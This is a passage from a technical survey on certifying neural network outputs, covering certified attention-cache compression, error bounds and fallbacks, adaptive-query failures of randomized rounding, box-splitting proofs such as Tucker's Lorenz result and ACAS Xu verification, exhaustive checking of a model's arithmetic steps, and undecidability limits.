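g(x) = r(x) otherwise

Suppose the checker is sound, meaning that φ(x, f(x)) is true whenever the checker passes at x, and suppose φ(x, r(x)) is true for every x. Then φ(x, g(x)) is true for every x. If the checker passes at x, g returns f(x), which satisfies φ because the checker is sound. Otherwise, g returns r(x), which satisfies φ by assumption. The checker might run forever, so the system needs a time limit and must treat a timeout as a failure to pass.

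Pointwise certificates can therefore produce a global guarantee, although it applies to g, not f. Nobody needs to know beforehand which inputs will pass. In the earlier domain of 1,000 prompts, the auditor had certificates for only 180. A system that ran the same checker on each prompt as it arrived, and had a suitable fallback, would give acceptable output on all 1,000.

The drawback is the *fallback rate*, the share of inputs on which the checker doesn't pass. A checker that never passes is sound, but a system built on it always uses the fallback. If the model and its check together use compute a and the fallback uses b, the average compute per input is a + ρb at a fallback rate of ρ. That is less than b only if ρ is below 1 − a/b, so a model and check that together use 40% as much compute as the fallback save nothing once 60% of inputs need the fallback. An attacker can slow the system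 by finding inputs that fail the check, but can't make it return an unacceptable output.

*CSV-Decode* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of per-input certification, in the last layer of a language model. It usually proves which token has the highest logit without computing a logit for every token in the vocabulary. It sorts the tokens' vectors into clusters beforehand. If a cluster has centre μ and radius R, and the model's final vector is h, no logit in the cluster can exceed μ·h + R‖h‖ (plus a constant that some models add). Suppose the best logit so far is 6, and a cluster has μ·h = 3 and R = 0.5, with ‖h‖ = 4. The cluster's logits are at most 5, so the program can skip it. When the program can skip every remaining cluster, the best token so far is proved to be the top token. If it opens too many clusters without proving this, it computes all the logits. This happened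 in fewer than 2% of steps, and on average the program computed 18.4% of the logits.

Another fallback in the same program doubles the permitted error when the check fails. A system that uses this fallback can't be said to meet the original tolerance, because the fallback doesn't meet it.

### Fallbacks for fidelity and for harmful content

A claim of fidelity always has an exact fallback, which is to run the reference computation, because that has zero error. Developers avoid running it only because it takes more time or memory.

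There is no comparable reference for harmful content, since nobody has a slower computation that is known to produce only harmless text. The developer must first write a specification that a checker can test, such as a program that labels responses as acceptable or not. The usual fallback is then to refuse or to pass the request to a human reviewer. (Some researchers build the refusal into the network by training it with an extra "abstain" class.)

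If the specification only forbids certain outputs, a fixed refusal meets it on every prompt, and the proof applies. If it also requires the system to help someone who describes a medical emergency, a refusal violates it. A human reviewer could meet both requirements but sometimes makes mistakes, so using one makes the assumption about r an empirical claim about reviewers. Refusing is also worse for the user than recomputing exactly. With a fallback rate of 10%, a system that recomputes is somewhat slower, while a chatbot that refuses turns away one request in ten.

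### Bounding one step of compressed attention

When a language model generates text, each attention layer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a *KV cache*. For Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1-8B, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 17 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the model reads all of it to produce each new token. A system can save memory by storing the cache in fewer bits, or save time by reading only part of it. In both cases, the baseline for comparison is ordinary attention over the full 16-bit cache.

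To bound the damage, let p be the exact attention weights and p̃ the approximate ones. The *total variation* between them is

TV = ½ Σ |p_t − p̃_t|

where the sum runs over the stored tokens. It is the share of attention that goes to the wrong tokens, and it can't exceed 1. If no value vector is longer than V_max, the shift in weights changes the attention output by at most 2 V_max TV.

Calver stores keys in 8 bits and values in 4. When it compresses a block of 16 tokens, it rounds each key entry to the nearest multiple of a step size, so the error is at most half a step. It then uses the step sizes and the current query to compute an upper bound Δ on the score errors, and from Δ it computes the bound TV ≤ tanh(Δ).

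The previous bound is valid but about twice as large as necessary when Δ is small. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a softmax bound based on how much the gap between two scores can change. If every score moves by at most Δ, a gap changes by at most 2Δ, and the total variation distance between the original and changed softmax distributions is at most tanh(Δ/2). No smaller bound holds in general, because two tokens whose scores start Δ apart and then swap reach this one exactly.

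Calver gets a much smaller error by estimating the attention from the 8-bit keys, then fetching the original 16-bit keys for the blocks that receive most of it. Suppose the remaining blocks have 0.5% of the estimated attention and Δ is 0.18, which Calver gives as a typical value. Their true share is at most 0.5% × e^0.36, or about 0.7%. Rounding changes each of their weights by a factor of at most e^0.36, or 43%, so they gain or lose at most 0.31% of the total attention, and the fetched blocks lose or gain the same amount in total. The output therefore changes by at most 0.006 V_max.

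Rounding the values adds a second error. The system records the largest value error in each block when it compresses the block, and later averages these errors, weighting each by the attention its block receives.

If the checks fail, the system can fetch more 16-bit keys, fetch 16-bit values, recompute one attention head, or recompute all heads in the layer. These steps need a full copy of the original cache in the computer's main memory, and the system reports an error if that copy is missing. The bounds also require that the stored step sizes match the data and that no calculation overflows.

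Calver's contract is that every attention output either comes with a computed error bound or is recomputed exactly. This is weaker than keeping every error below a chosen tolerance. The default rule fetches 16-bit values for any block whose own contribution to the error is too large, but many small contributions can still add up. Calver describes a stricter rule that continues until the total is within a budget. The bound and the fallback also use slightly different references, because the bound limits the difference between the compressed calculation and the same program running on 16-bit data, while the fallback uses a standard attention program that rounds differently.

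### A formula that passed 32,256 checks

Calver's Δ is the largest score error any token could have, so one badly rounded token makes the bound worse even if it receives almost no attention. In *WitCert*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a bound in which each token counts in proportion to the attention it receives.

Let ε_t be the error in the score of token t, and c_t a known limit with |ε_t| ≤ c_t. Write c̄ for the average of the c_t, weighted by the approximate attention p̃, and c_max for the largest. An early version of the project used the formula

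½ exp(2c_max) × (average of |c_t − c̄| + c̄(exp(c_max) − 1))

where the average also uses the weights p̃. The idea was that if all the limits are nearly equal, the errors shift all scores together and leave the softmax almost unchanged. But equal limits don't imply equal errors, because one score can be too high and another too low.

A two-token example shows the mistake. Let the approximate weights be 0.5 and 0.5, both limits 0.1, and the errors 0.1 and −0.1. The exact weights are then about 0.45 and 0.55, so the total variation is 0.0498. The formula gives 0.0064, which is 7.8 times too small.

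The formula had nevertheless passed 32,256 checks, because each check compared the average total variation over a batch of queries with the average bound. A certificate has to hold for each query, and comparing averages can miss a query where it fails. Suppose nine queries have a bound of 0.2 and a true value of 0.05, and the two-token case is the tenth. The average bound is 0.18 and the average true value is 0.05, so the batch passes even though the tenth query's bound is false.

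The replacement uses the quantity A = Σ p̃_t exp(c_t), where the sum runs over all tokens. The exact weight of token t is

p_t = p̃_t exp(−ε_t) / Z, where Z = Σ p̃_t exp(−ε_t)

Since −ε_t is at most c_t, Z is at most A. Z is also at least Σ p̃_t exp(−c_t), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum multiplied by A is at least 1, so Z is at least 1/A. The ratio p_t/p̃_t therefore lies between exp(−c_t)/A and A exp(c_t), and it differs from 1 by at most A exp(c_t) − 1. Averaging over the tokens with weights p̃_t turns exp(c_t) into another factor of A, which gives

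TV = ½ Σ p̃_t |p_t/p̃_t − 1| ≤ ½ (A² − 1)

Wei and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean and ran 500,000 trials designed to violate the new bound. The table compares the formulas on the two-token case and on a case where a badly rounded token receives very little attention.

| | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, limits 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.999 and 0.001, limits 0.01 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
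| Largest possible total variation | 0.0498 | 0.0017 |
| Flawed formula | 0.0064 | 0.077 |
| ½(A² − 1) | 0.111 | 0.012 |
| tanh(Δ) | 0.100 | 0.76 |
| tanh(Δ/2) | 0.050 | 0.46 |

The new bound is the loosest valid one in the first case and by far the tightest in the second. It isn't always the tightest when errors are uneven. If the limit for the rarely used token were 10 instead of 1, A would be about 23 and the bound would be above 260, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1.

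### Spreading a failure probability over a whole response

The new bound needs a limit c_t for every token, and WitCert has two ways to get one. The first works with any method that stores an approximate version of each key. When the system writes a key, it records the size of the rounding error in each of several groups of entries, and at each step it combines these sizes with the current query. This limit is certain and holds for every query. But it is calculated as if all the errors pushed the score in the same direction, which made it 1,289 times too large with 4-bit keys.

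The second method makes the rounding errors random so that they tend to cancel. With a step size of 1, it adds a random number between −½ and ½ before rounding and subtracts the same number afterwards. For example, if the entry is 2.3 and the random number is 0.4, it rounds 2.7 to 3 and stores 3 in the cache. When it reads the key, it subtracts 0.4 to get 2.6. The error is equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½, whatever the entry was.

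If independent errors of this type add up to a total with standard deviation ς, the total exceeds

ς √(2 ln(2/δ))

in absolute value with probability at most δ. A bound of this form is called *sub-Gaussian*, because the tails shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. The certificate can now be false, with a probability of at most δ over the random numbers.

Certifying a 512-token response from a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer takes 32 × 32 × 512 = 524,288 checks, one per head for each token. The probability that at least one check is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, whether or not the checks are independent (the *union bound*). That sum stays within 0.01 if each check's error probability is at most 0.01/524,288, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸.

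Reducing the allowance from δ = 0.01 to δ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ widens the limit only from 3.3ς to 6.1ς, a factor of about 1.9. With Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the standard deviation, the limit would go from 10ς to about 7,200ς. The increase is smaller when each check already covers many tokens. If each check must hold for 8,192 token scores at once, dividing the allowance across the response widens the limit by a factor of about 1.4.

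The random limit can remain well below the certain one even after this widening. For a key with 128 entries, a rounding step of s, and a query whose entries all have size 1, the largest possible error in the dot product is 64s. The sub-Gaussian limit, with the budget spread over the response and 8,192 tokens, is about 24s.

*Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (Li, 2026) describes a system that chooses partly at random which tokens to read. Each token has an unnormalised weight w, scaled so that the largest is 1. For a threshold τ, the system always includes tokens with w of at least τ. It includes any other token with probability w/τ and, if included, counts its weight as τ. If τ is 0.1, a token with a weight of 0.02 has a one-in-five chance of inclusion and counts as 0.1 when included, so it contributes 0.02 on average.

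The system then lowers the threshold step by step, adding tokens to the sample, until the confidence bound on the error is within the target. Stopping at the first favourable result would normally invalidate the bound, so Li divides the failure probability among all 161 possible thresholds to make their bounds hold simultaneously. If no threshold gives a bound within the target, the head uses exact attention.

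Li's guarantee is that a certificate is both issued and wrong with probability at most δ. The probability that an issued certificate is wrong can be higher. If δ = 0.05 and the check passes only 10% of the time, up to half of the issued certificates could be false. In Li's experiments the check always passed, so the two probabilities were equal.

The main experiments allow a failure probability of δ = 0.05 for each head at each step. Over 524,288 calls, these probabilities add up to about 26,000, so they give no guarantee for a whole response. Dividing 0.05 by the number of calls gives one, but requires reading 1.50 to 1.69 times as many keys.

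### What the three systems measured

| System | What the certificate bounds | Main assumption | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calver | Error in one head's output at one step | Correct step sizes, original cache available | 16-bit attention |
| WitCert, random rounding | Total variation of one head's attention, plus value error | Query independent of the rounding | Original keys and values |
| Li | Error in one head's output, relative to the size of the values | Query, keys and values independent of the sampling | Exact attention |

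Calver tested Llama 3.1-8B on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. On language modelling and retrieval, the system matched the uncompressed cache to within noise and prevented the severe failures that occurred with unchecked 8-bit keys and 4-bit values. Performance dropped at short lengths on some tasks that depend heavily on accurate values, until Calver tightened the tolerance.

Wei and colleagues allowed a total variation of 0.2 and a 1% chance of failure per request. For three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, their random-rounding certificate passed in 54% to 81% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% for tanh(Δ). The comparison somewhat favours their method, because tanh(Δ/2) would have passed more often than tanh(Δ), and because the tanh bound always holds while theirs may fail. For a model of 72 billion parameters, their certificate passed in only 25% to 30% of cases.

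In one test, WitCert fell back to exact recomputation 27% of the time, and the error in those cases dropped by a factor of 27.6. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the check selects the cases that need help, but exact recomputation removes most of the error from any case it is applied to. Before the fallback, the selected cases had an average error of 0.0092, not much above the compressed calculation's 0.0081 in the other cases.

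Developers can also lower the fallback rate by compressing less. WitCert keeps a few pairs of especially large key entries in 16 bits. In one test, raising the number of pairs from 4 to 16 reduced the memory saving from 43% to 25%, and the check then passed every time.

Some uses of the WitCert bound don't produce a certificate. On six difficult long-text tasks, a crude 8-bit format lowered the average score from 79.3 to 22.8, and recomputing the parts with the highest bounds restored it to 79.7. But the system recomputed only where the bound was above 5. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a bound of 4 proves nothing, and the system was using the bound as an estimator. For a 2-bit format, the system used a threshold of 0.2, so the results it returned were certified. However, only about one case in 20,000 initially passed the check, so the restored score reflects the fallback far more than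 the compressed cache.

The whole method fails if the fallback is faulty. In the first complete run of one version of WitCert, the average score fell to 2.0. The program had set aside memory for the original cache but never filled it, so each fallback loaded zeros. An earlier test had passed because it only checked that the program didn't crash and that data moved. After the fix, the score was 78.8, compared with 78.7 without compression.

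Wei and colleagues also rebuilt Calver's system from its description, since Calver had published no code. Both the rebuilt system and WitCert kept the quality of the original model on short tests. The rebuilt system needed a full copy of the cache in main memory and transferred 264 megabytes from there per request. WitCert needed no copy and no transfer as long as its check passed, but without the copy it can only report a failed check, not repair it. In a separate test with repair switched on, WitCert kept a copy and transferred about 2.8 gigabytes for a typical request.

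Li tested three models with inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. In 120 combinations of model, data and settings, no error exceeded its certified limit and no head needed exact attention. With a target error of 0.1, the system fully read between 0.4% and 2.7% of the tokens, and its largest error was 0.029. The best competing method for each setting read about as many tokens and had largest errors between 0.39 and 1.62. The saving in memory traffic is smaller than the saving in tokens fully read, because the system must scan a 4-bit version of every key before choosing which tokens to read fully.

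Li's target is also less strict than it sounds, because it measures error relative to the size of the values, which often cancel in the attention output. For the median head in one test, a target of 0.1 permits an error equal to 36% of the output's length. The observed errors were typically about a tenth of the permitted amount or less.

### When later queries depend on earlier outputs

A probability statement about random rounding assumes the query doesn't depend on the random numbers. Suppose a key has 100 entries and the system stores each with an error of +0.01 or −0.01, chosen once by a fair coin. For a query chosen beforehand, with every entry equal to 1 or −1, most of the errors cancel. The sub-Gaussian formula limits the total error to 0.33 with probability 99%.

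Someone who knows the true key and can choose queries after seeing earlier answers can learn the sign of every error from 100 queries that each pick out a single entry. Their next query can match all the signs, so the errors add up to 1, three times the limit. A smaller δ for each check doesn't help, because this last query is certain to be bad for these particular coin tosses.

Drawing fresh random numbers for each query solves the problem. Given everything that happened before a step, the query is fixed and the new random numbers are independent of it, so the check fails with probability at most δ regardless of what earlier answers revealed. By the union bound, the probability that any check fails is then at most the sum of the failure probabilities of all the steps.

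Researchers know this problem well from *sketches*, small random summaries of large datasets. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, survey how methods that are reliable on fixed data often fail when later data depends on earlier answers. The two general remedies are to refresh the sketch's random numbers or to hide them (*Adaptively Robust Resettable Streaming*, 2026). One way to refresh them is to keep several independent sketches and move to a new one whenever the answer has changed noticeably. Hiding them works only for a limited time. For counting distinct items, *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes matching upper and lower bounds showing that a sketch of size k can handle roughly k² queries that depend on earlier answers.

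Even without an adversary, a language model's queries depend on its earlier outputs. Rounding errors affect the attention output, which affects the next token, which affects the next query. This is a problem for WitCert's random rounding because the system chooses the random numbers when it writes a key and keeps the rounded result. To use new ones, it would have to compress the original key again. Wei and colleagues therefore state that their probabilistic theorem doesn't cover ordinary text generation. Their deterministic limit and Calver's bound do cover it, because both hold for every possible query.

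Wei and colleagues looked for violations during ordinary generation and found none in 1,000 requests, which involved about 50 million checks. They infer a failure rate below 0.3% per request with 95% confidence. But the requests came from only 50 prompts, each run with 20 sets of random numbers, so they provide less evidence about new prompts than 1,000 different prompts would. None of the prompts was designed to exploit the rounding errors.

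Li avoids the problem by drawing new random numbers at every step, separately for each layer and each group of heads that share a cache. The layers need separate numbers because the query in one layer depends on the outputs of the layers below. Redrawing adds a median of only 4% to the time for attention, because the random numbers only determine which tokens the system reads and leave the stored cache unchanged. When Li reused the same numbers at every step, task scores stayed about the same, but the model's next-token probabilities were 1.4 to 1.8 times further from those of exact attention in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

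### From attention steps to a finished answer

Even if every certificate in a response is correct, together they don't guarantee anything about the text. Each certificate compares approximate attention with exact attention for the query and cache that the layer actually received. From the second layer onwards, that query already contains errors from earlier layers. The cache contains such errors too, because the model computed the keys and values of its generated tokens from approximate outputs. The uncompressed model would have had a different query and cache.

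To bound the difference from the uncompressed model, an analyst has to know how much each later layer can magnify an error. The recurrence for rounding errors, e_m ≤ Λ_m e_(m−1) + Ψ_m, applies again, with the certified error in place of Ψ_m. The certificates provide small values of Ψ_m but do not reduce the magnification factors Λ_m.

Falling back to exact attention doesn't restore the uncompressed computation either. If a check fails in layer 20, exact attention in that layer still starts from the query that layers 1 to 19 produced, which may already contain approximation error. To recover the reference result, the system would have to recompute everything from the first approximate step onward.

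In practice, errors grow much less than the worst case allows. Wei and colleagues applied a 2-bit format to one layer at a time in a 28-layer model, and no single layer caused a wrong answer on a simple retrieval task. With the format in all layers, accuracy was 95.8%, even though the total variation exceeded 0.2 in 22% of the attention steps. They conclude that errors accumulating across layers cause the damage. The evidence for this is thin, since 95.8% means one wrong answer in 24, but the experiment does show that a model can answer correctly even when many local checks fail.

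*Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) argues that matching exact attention isn't always the right goal. In its mathematical model of a retrieval task, ignoring many weakly attended tokens can remove noise and bring the output closer to the desired answer. The "Cert" in CertKV, the paper's compression method, refers to exact accounting of the memory it uses, and the paper makes no unconditional guarantee about later queries.

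Text generation adds another difficulty, because a tiny change in the logits can change a token when the top two logits are close, and the model then continues a different text. Wei and colleagues monitored 1,000 requests and found that about 63% of the responses eventually diverged from the uncompressed model's. Li found that 79% to 98% of answers were identical to those from exact attention, depending on the model and the task, and that average scores stayed within one point.

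Suppose an analyst proved that every final logit is within Δ = 0.05 of its reference value, whatever the preceding text. By the tanh(Δ/2) bound, the total variation between the two next-token distributions would be at most 0.025, so at each step the two models could draw the same token with probability at least 0.975. Over 512 tokens, the union bound on the probability of any difference is 512 × 0.025 = 12.8, which is useless because it exceeds 1. Reducing that bound to 0.05 would require logits accurate to about 0.0002.

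Exact certificates are different because they leave no error to accumulate. Suppose a system runs every layer exactly and uses greedy decoding. It accepts a token only when the cluster check in *CSV-Decode* proves that the token has the highest logit, and otherwise it computes all the logits. The first token then matches the reference model's, so the second step starts from the same text and also gives a matching token. By induction, the whole answer is identical apart from rounding. The standard version of CSV-Decode doesn't have this property, because it can also stop when it has only proved that the probabilities are approximately right.

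## Can certificates for small regions be joined to cover every input?

A local certificate covers every input in a small region, so a collection of them covers the whole domain if the regions leave no gaps. Mathematicians have proved difficult theorems this way, and engineers have applied the method to small neural networks. For ordinary prompts to a language model, the number of regions is far too large to check. Researchers have reached full coverage only by restricting either what the model can read or how it carries information forward.

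### Dividing a domain into boxes

Branch and bound can join the certificates when applied to the whole domain instead of a ball around one input. Once every box is certified, the property holds on the whole domain, because each certificate covers every point of its box and the two halves of a split box share the boundary between them, leaving no gap.

*Validated Numerics for Pedestrians* (Tucker, 2005) gives the theorem that justifies splitting a domain into smaller boxes. For a large class of functions, the interval enclosure over a box overestimates the true range by at most K times the width of the box, where K is a constant. If the smallest true margin on the domain is m, any box narrower than m/K can be certified. A domain with d dimensions and sides of length L then needs about (KL/m)ᵈ boxes. If KL/m = 100, this is 100 boxes in one dimension, 10 billion in five and 10¹⁵³⁶ in 768. Splitting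 only the boxes that fail can greatly reduce the number, but it usually still grows very quickly with the dimension.

Boxes can find failures that test points miss. One of Tucker's examples is the function

1 − 2 exp(−ρ²(x − ½)²)

for x between −5 and 5. With ρ = 10⁶, the function is almost exactly 1 nearly everywhere but drops to −1 at x = ½. It is negative only on an interval about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ wide, so a million random test points would have about a 15% chance of hitting it. The interval method discards a piece only when the enclosure there excludes zero. It can't discard a piece that contains a sign change, so it keeps splitting until it has located both ends of the negative interval to within 10⁻¹⁰.

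### Tucker's proof about the Lorenz equations

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three differential equations as a crude model of the atmosphere. Simulations suggested that almost all trajectories approach the same intricate set, a *strange attractor*, on which nearby trajectories soon separate. Simulations could not prove this, because each follows one approximate trajectory for a limited time and the conjecture covered infinitely many trajectories for all future time. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) gave a computer-assisted proof.

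Tucker laid a grid of squares, each 1/128 wide, on a plane that the trajectories cross repeatedly. The program began with one square and used interval arithmetic to enclose the paths of all its points until they next crossed the plane from above. Whenever the enclosure grew too large, the program split it and followed the pieces separately. It then repeated this process for each new square that the returning pieces overlapped.

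The process ended with 7,260 squares on the list, and the symmetry of the equations supplied a mirror image of each. A finite number of calculations, each covering a single circuit, showed that every trajectory that starts in these squares and comes back to the plane lands in them again. By induction, it does so at every later return.

Splitting did not work near the origin, which is an equilibrium. Trajectories that pass close to it can take arbitrarily long to return, and some approach it and never return. Tucker's program therefore stopped tracking a piece step by step when it entered a small cube around the origin. Tucker derived a change of coordinates that makes the motion inside the cube almost linear, so a formula with a proved error bound shows where the piece leaves. The program also bounded how fast nearby trajectories separate. The computation took 20 machines about 100 hours.

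### A controller with five inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural-network version became a standard test for verifiers, partly because it has only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the benchmark as 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Every network has five outputs, which determine the turn advisory. For each of the benchmark's ten safety properties, a verifier must prove that a condition on the outputs holds for every input within given ranges. An exact method gave correct results for one of the properties but ran out of time on three networks.

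Such a property concerns one advisory at a time, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) divided the possible starting situations into cells and bounded the joint behaviour of the aircraft and the networks from each cell. When the program could not prove a cell safe, it halved the cell along every dimension. This gave the first sound safety guarantees for the whole neural system, but some starting situations remained unproved.

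Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, rounded the state of the system to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. A cell that cannot be certified however finely it is split may therefore contain a real failure, in which case no better bound would certify it.

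### How many regions a language model would need

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts of exactly 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

Checking all of these prompts at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Most of them are gibberish, but they still have to be checked because an attacker could enter one.

Dividing embedding space into boxes increases the number of regions to certify even further. Halving each axis of a 768-dimensional embedding once gives 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹, boxes for a single token, and almost all of them contain no token. An input of 20 tokens has 15,360 axes, and halving each once gives about 10⁴⁶²⁴ boxes. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes.

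Fewer certificates are needed if each one covers many prompts. For example, each certificate could allow a certain number of alternative tokens at every position, in any combination, with no overlap between certificates.

| Tokens allowed at each position | Prompts per certificate | Certificates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁹⁴ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10⁷⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁴ |
| 17,700 | 10⁸⁵ | 10⁹ |

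Covering the domain with a billion certificates would require each one to allow about a third of the vocabulary at every position. In the small three-layer model that Shi and colleagues tested, the certified radius did not reach the nearest word that changed the answer, even when only one position varied. Covering all prompts in practice therefore requires either a much stronger kind of local certificate or a domain with far fewer cases.

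### Checking every prompt in a small domain

Feng and Stiller built their domains of 4,096 prompts by combining eight choices for each of four features, such as the role the user claims and the form of output requested. They found 30 combinations of secret and model version that leaked and 18 that were safe on every prompt in the domain. An auditor who sees only whether each prompt leaks must check all 4,096 to be certain that a combination is safe, because the last unchecked prompt could be the one that leaks.

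These verdicts applied to running the model on one prompt at a time. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches of eight, the leak result changed for 342 combinations of secret, model version and prompt. Most of these changes did not change the verdict on the domain, but one model version that was safe with single prompts leaked its secret on one prompt when prompts were batched. Repeating the single-prompt runs in the same order reproduced every output.

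The verdicts also did not cover other prompts. An automated search extracted the same secret from that model version with a prompt of a different kind. The search also ran the model differently, so the change of prompt may not fully explain the result.

### Exact arithmetic from 2,446 checks

A finite check can cover infinitely many problems if the model solves them all using the same small set of steps. Mohsenvand (2026) did this for arithmetic in *Sketchpad*, using a vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters. An ordinary program, the runtime, lays the problem out on a grid. At each step it shows the model three cells and the name of an operation. The model returns a digit, a carry and, where needed, the next operation. The runtime writes the results on the grid and moves to the next three cells. The grid is the model's only record of earlier steps.

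To add 58 and 67, for example, the model reads these views:

| Carry | Upper digit | Lower digit | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 8 | 7 | 15: write 5, carry 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 12: write 2, carry 1 |
| 1 | blank | blank | 1 |
| blank | blank | blank | stop |

The carry is blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or one of ten digits, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. A sum of 1,000-digit numbers needs more steps than this one but no new views. Multiplication adds 1,553 views, and subtraction and division add 651, which makes 2,446 in all. Square roots and greatest common divisors use the same views.

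Induction on the number of steps makes the finite check sufficient. If c_t is the state of the grid and the runtime after t steps, and f is the model, then

c_(t+1) = paint(c_t, f(view(c_t)))

where "paint" writes the model's answer on the grid. Suppose that the run has been correct up to step t. The next view is then one of the 2,446, the model answers it correctly, and the runtime writes the correct result. The run is therefore correct after step t + 1 as well, and so on for a problem of any length. Tucker's proof has the same form, with squares in place of views.

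The argument fails if the model can also read its earlier steps, as it does in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is then enough, by constructing a model for any such set that passes every test and fails later. The model looks up the right answer with a margin R, but an attention head adds

4Rk / (e^c + n)

to the logit of a wrong answer, where n is the number of tokens in the context after the first, k is the number of those tokens that mark events, and c is a fixed score for the first token. If the longest test has 100 tokens, the construction sets e^c to 305. In any test, the addition is at most 400/405 of R, so the right answer wins. In a context of 1,000 tokens, half of which mark events, it is about 1.5R and the wrong answer wins.

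Without extra training, the model passed 12 of the 2,446 views. Mohsenvand trained a small set of additional weights on all 2,446, repeating any view with a low margin, until the model passed every one. The resulting system was then tested on 220 sums and products of up to 1,000 digits and answered all of them correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of ten other models, answered 217 correctly.

### What the complete check leaves open

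All 2,446 views passed in a 3.5-minute check on the laptop that ran the system. The smallest margin was 3.02 logits, so the answers stay the same if every logit changes by less than half that, 1.51.

The system needs this allowance because the check processed one view at a time, but in use the program can process 32 together, which changes the rounding. Mohsenvand placed every view in random batches of 2, 4 and 32, and no logit moved by more than 1.09. This is good evidence but not a proof, because the test tried only one batch of 32 for each view, out of about 10⁷¹ possible batches.

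Other hardware can change the logits too. On a new graphics processor, the program by default rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest margins, although the guarantee requires rechecking all of them. Lower precision can cause much larger changes. In an earlier version of the system, 4-bit arithmetic changed some margins from 9.4 to −8.9.

The guarantee also requires the runtime to present only views from the list, which it checks at each step, and to have correct procedures for tasks such as long division. Mohsenvand proved the general theorems in the proof assistant Lean but did not formalise these properties of the runtime. When a version of the model had to set up the calculation itself, it did so correctly for 92.8% of word problems. In the remaining cases, the arithmetic would be exact but applied to the wrong calculation.

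### Recurrent models and contexts of any length

Recurrent models read text one token at a time and summarise it in a state of fixed size. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* studies designs, including one called Mamba, in which each number h in the state follows the rule

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t

The values of a_t and u_t depend on the input but not on the state, and a_t lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every permitted token a_t is between 0.8 and 0.9, and u_t is between −0.1 and 0.1. If h is between −1 and 1, its next value is too, because its magnitude is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. If h starts at zero, it therefore stays in this interval however many tokens the model reads. A verifier can then certify the model's answer to a document by starting from the whole interval instead of a particular state.

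The shape of the region matters in recurrent models that rotate pairs of state numbers, because an upright box must grow to contain a rotated copy of itself. In one example, inputs vary by up to ε and the true state never moves further than 5ε from zero, but the box grows by 20% at every step. After 100 steps, its half-width is about 200 million ε. Discs do not grow when rotated. On two trained models of this kind, discs certified 89% and 93.5% of documents after a context of unlimited length, for tiny changes to the embeddings, while boxes certified none.

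The contexts in these experiments were much more restricted than arbitrary text. In the main setting, one passage repeats any number of times before a film review, and each copy can contain different synonyms. For a small model trained with this certificate as part of its objective, the method certified 72.2% of reviews for every number of repetitions, only slightly below the 73.8% certified for a single copy. The model's ordinary accuracy was 83.7%. For models without such training, the method certified at most 0.5% of reviews, even when each embedding entry could change by only 10⁻⁸.

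A second setting allows any sequence of tokens from a chosen set. With a single neutral token, the method certified 85.5% and 75.7% of reviews for two types of model. With sets of 8 or 64 tokens, it certified none. The models in this test could retain information for only a limited time, and after 4,096 neutral tokens they retained no detectable evidence of a document. Losing earlier information makes a long context easier to certify, but many applications need the model to retain it. All the models had two layers. The certificates apply to exact arithmetic with the stored weights, not to the rounded arithmetic of a deployed network.

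### Why attention needs a different argument

A transformer's cache of keys and values grows with the context, so no box of fixed dimension can contain it. An attention head's output stays within the range of the value vectors at any context length, but that range is often too wide to certify an answer, because a long enough context can take almost all the attention away from the token that matters.

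Suppose that the important token's score is 5 higher than the score of each of n other tokens. Its attention weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n) ≈ 148 / (148 + n)

This is 50% when n is 148 and about 1% when n is 14,800. In the recurrent example, an old token's influence shrinks by at least 10% at each step, but in attention, a token far back in the context can have as much influence as a recent one.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) explains that a model must multiply its attention scores by log n to pick out specific positions in arbitrarily long inputs. In the example, this would change e⁵ to n⁵, and the important token's weight would approach 1 as n grows. A proof for unlimited contexts could use this scaling, but it would have to track how the scores change with length instead of relying on a fixed box.

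### When no algorithm can decide

A complete check of a model's steps does not always reveal what the model will eventually do. Mohsenvand cites work by Lewandowski and colleagues, who confirmed that a language model correctly follows all 1,857 rules of a system that can carry out any computation. Even so, no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will ever produce a forbidden output.

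A similar limit applies to transformers that read an input once and answer yes or no. If "yes" means the input violates a specification, a global guarantee states that no input gets a yes. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether this holds for all transformers of the type that theorists usually study. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, extended the result to much simpler transformers, with two softmax attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens.

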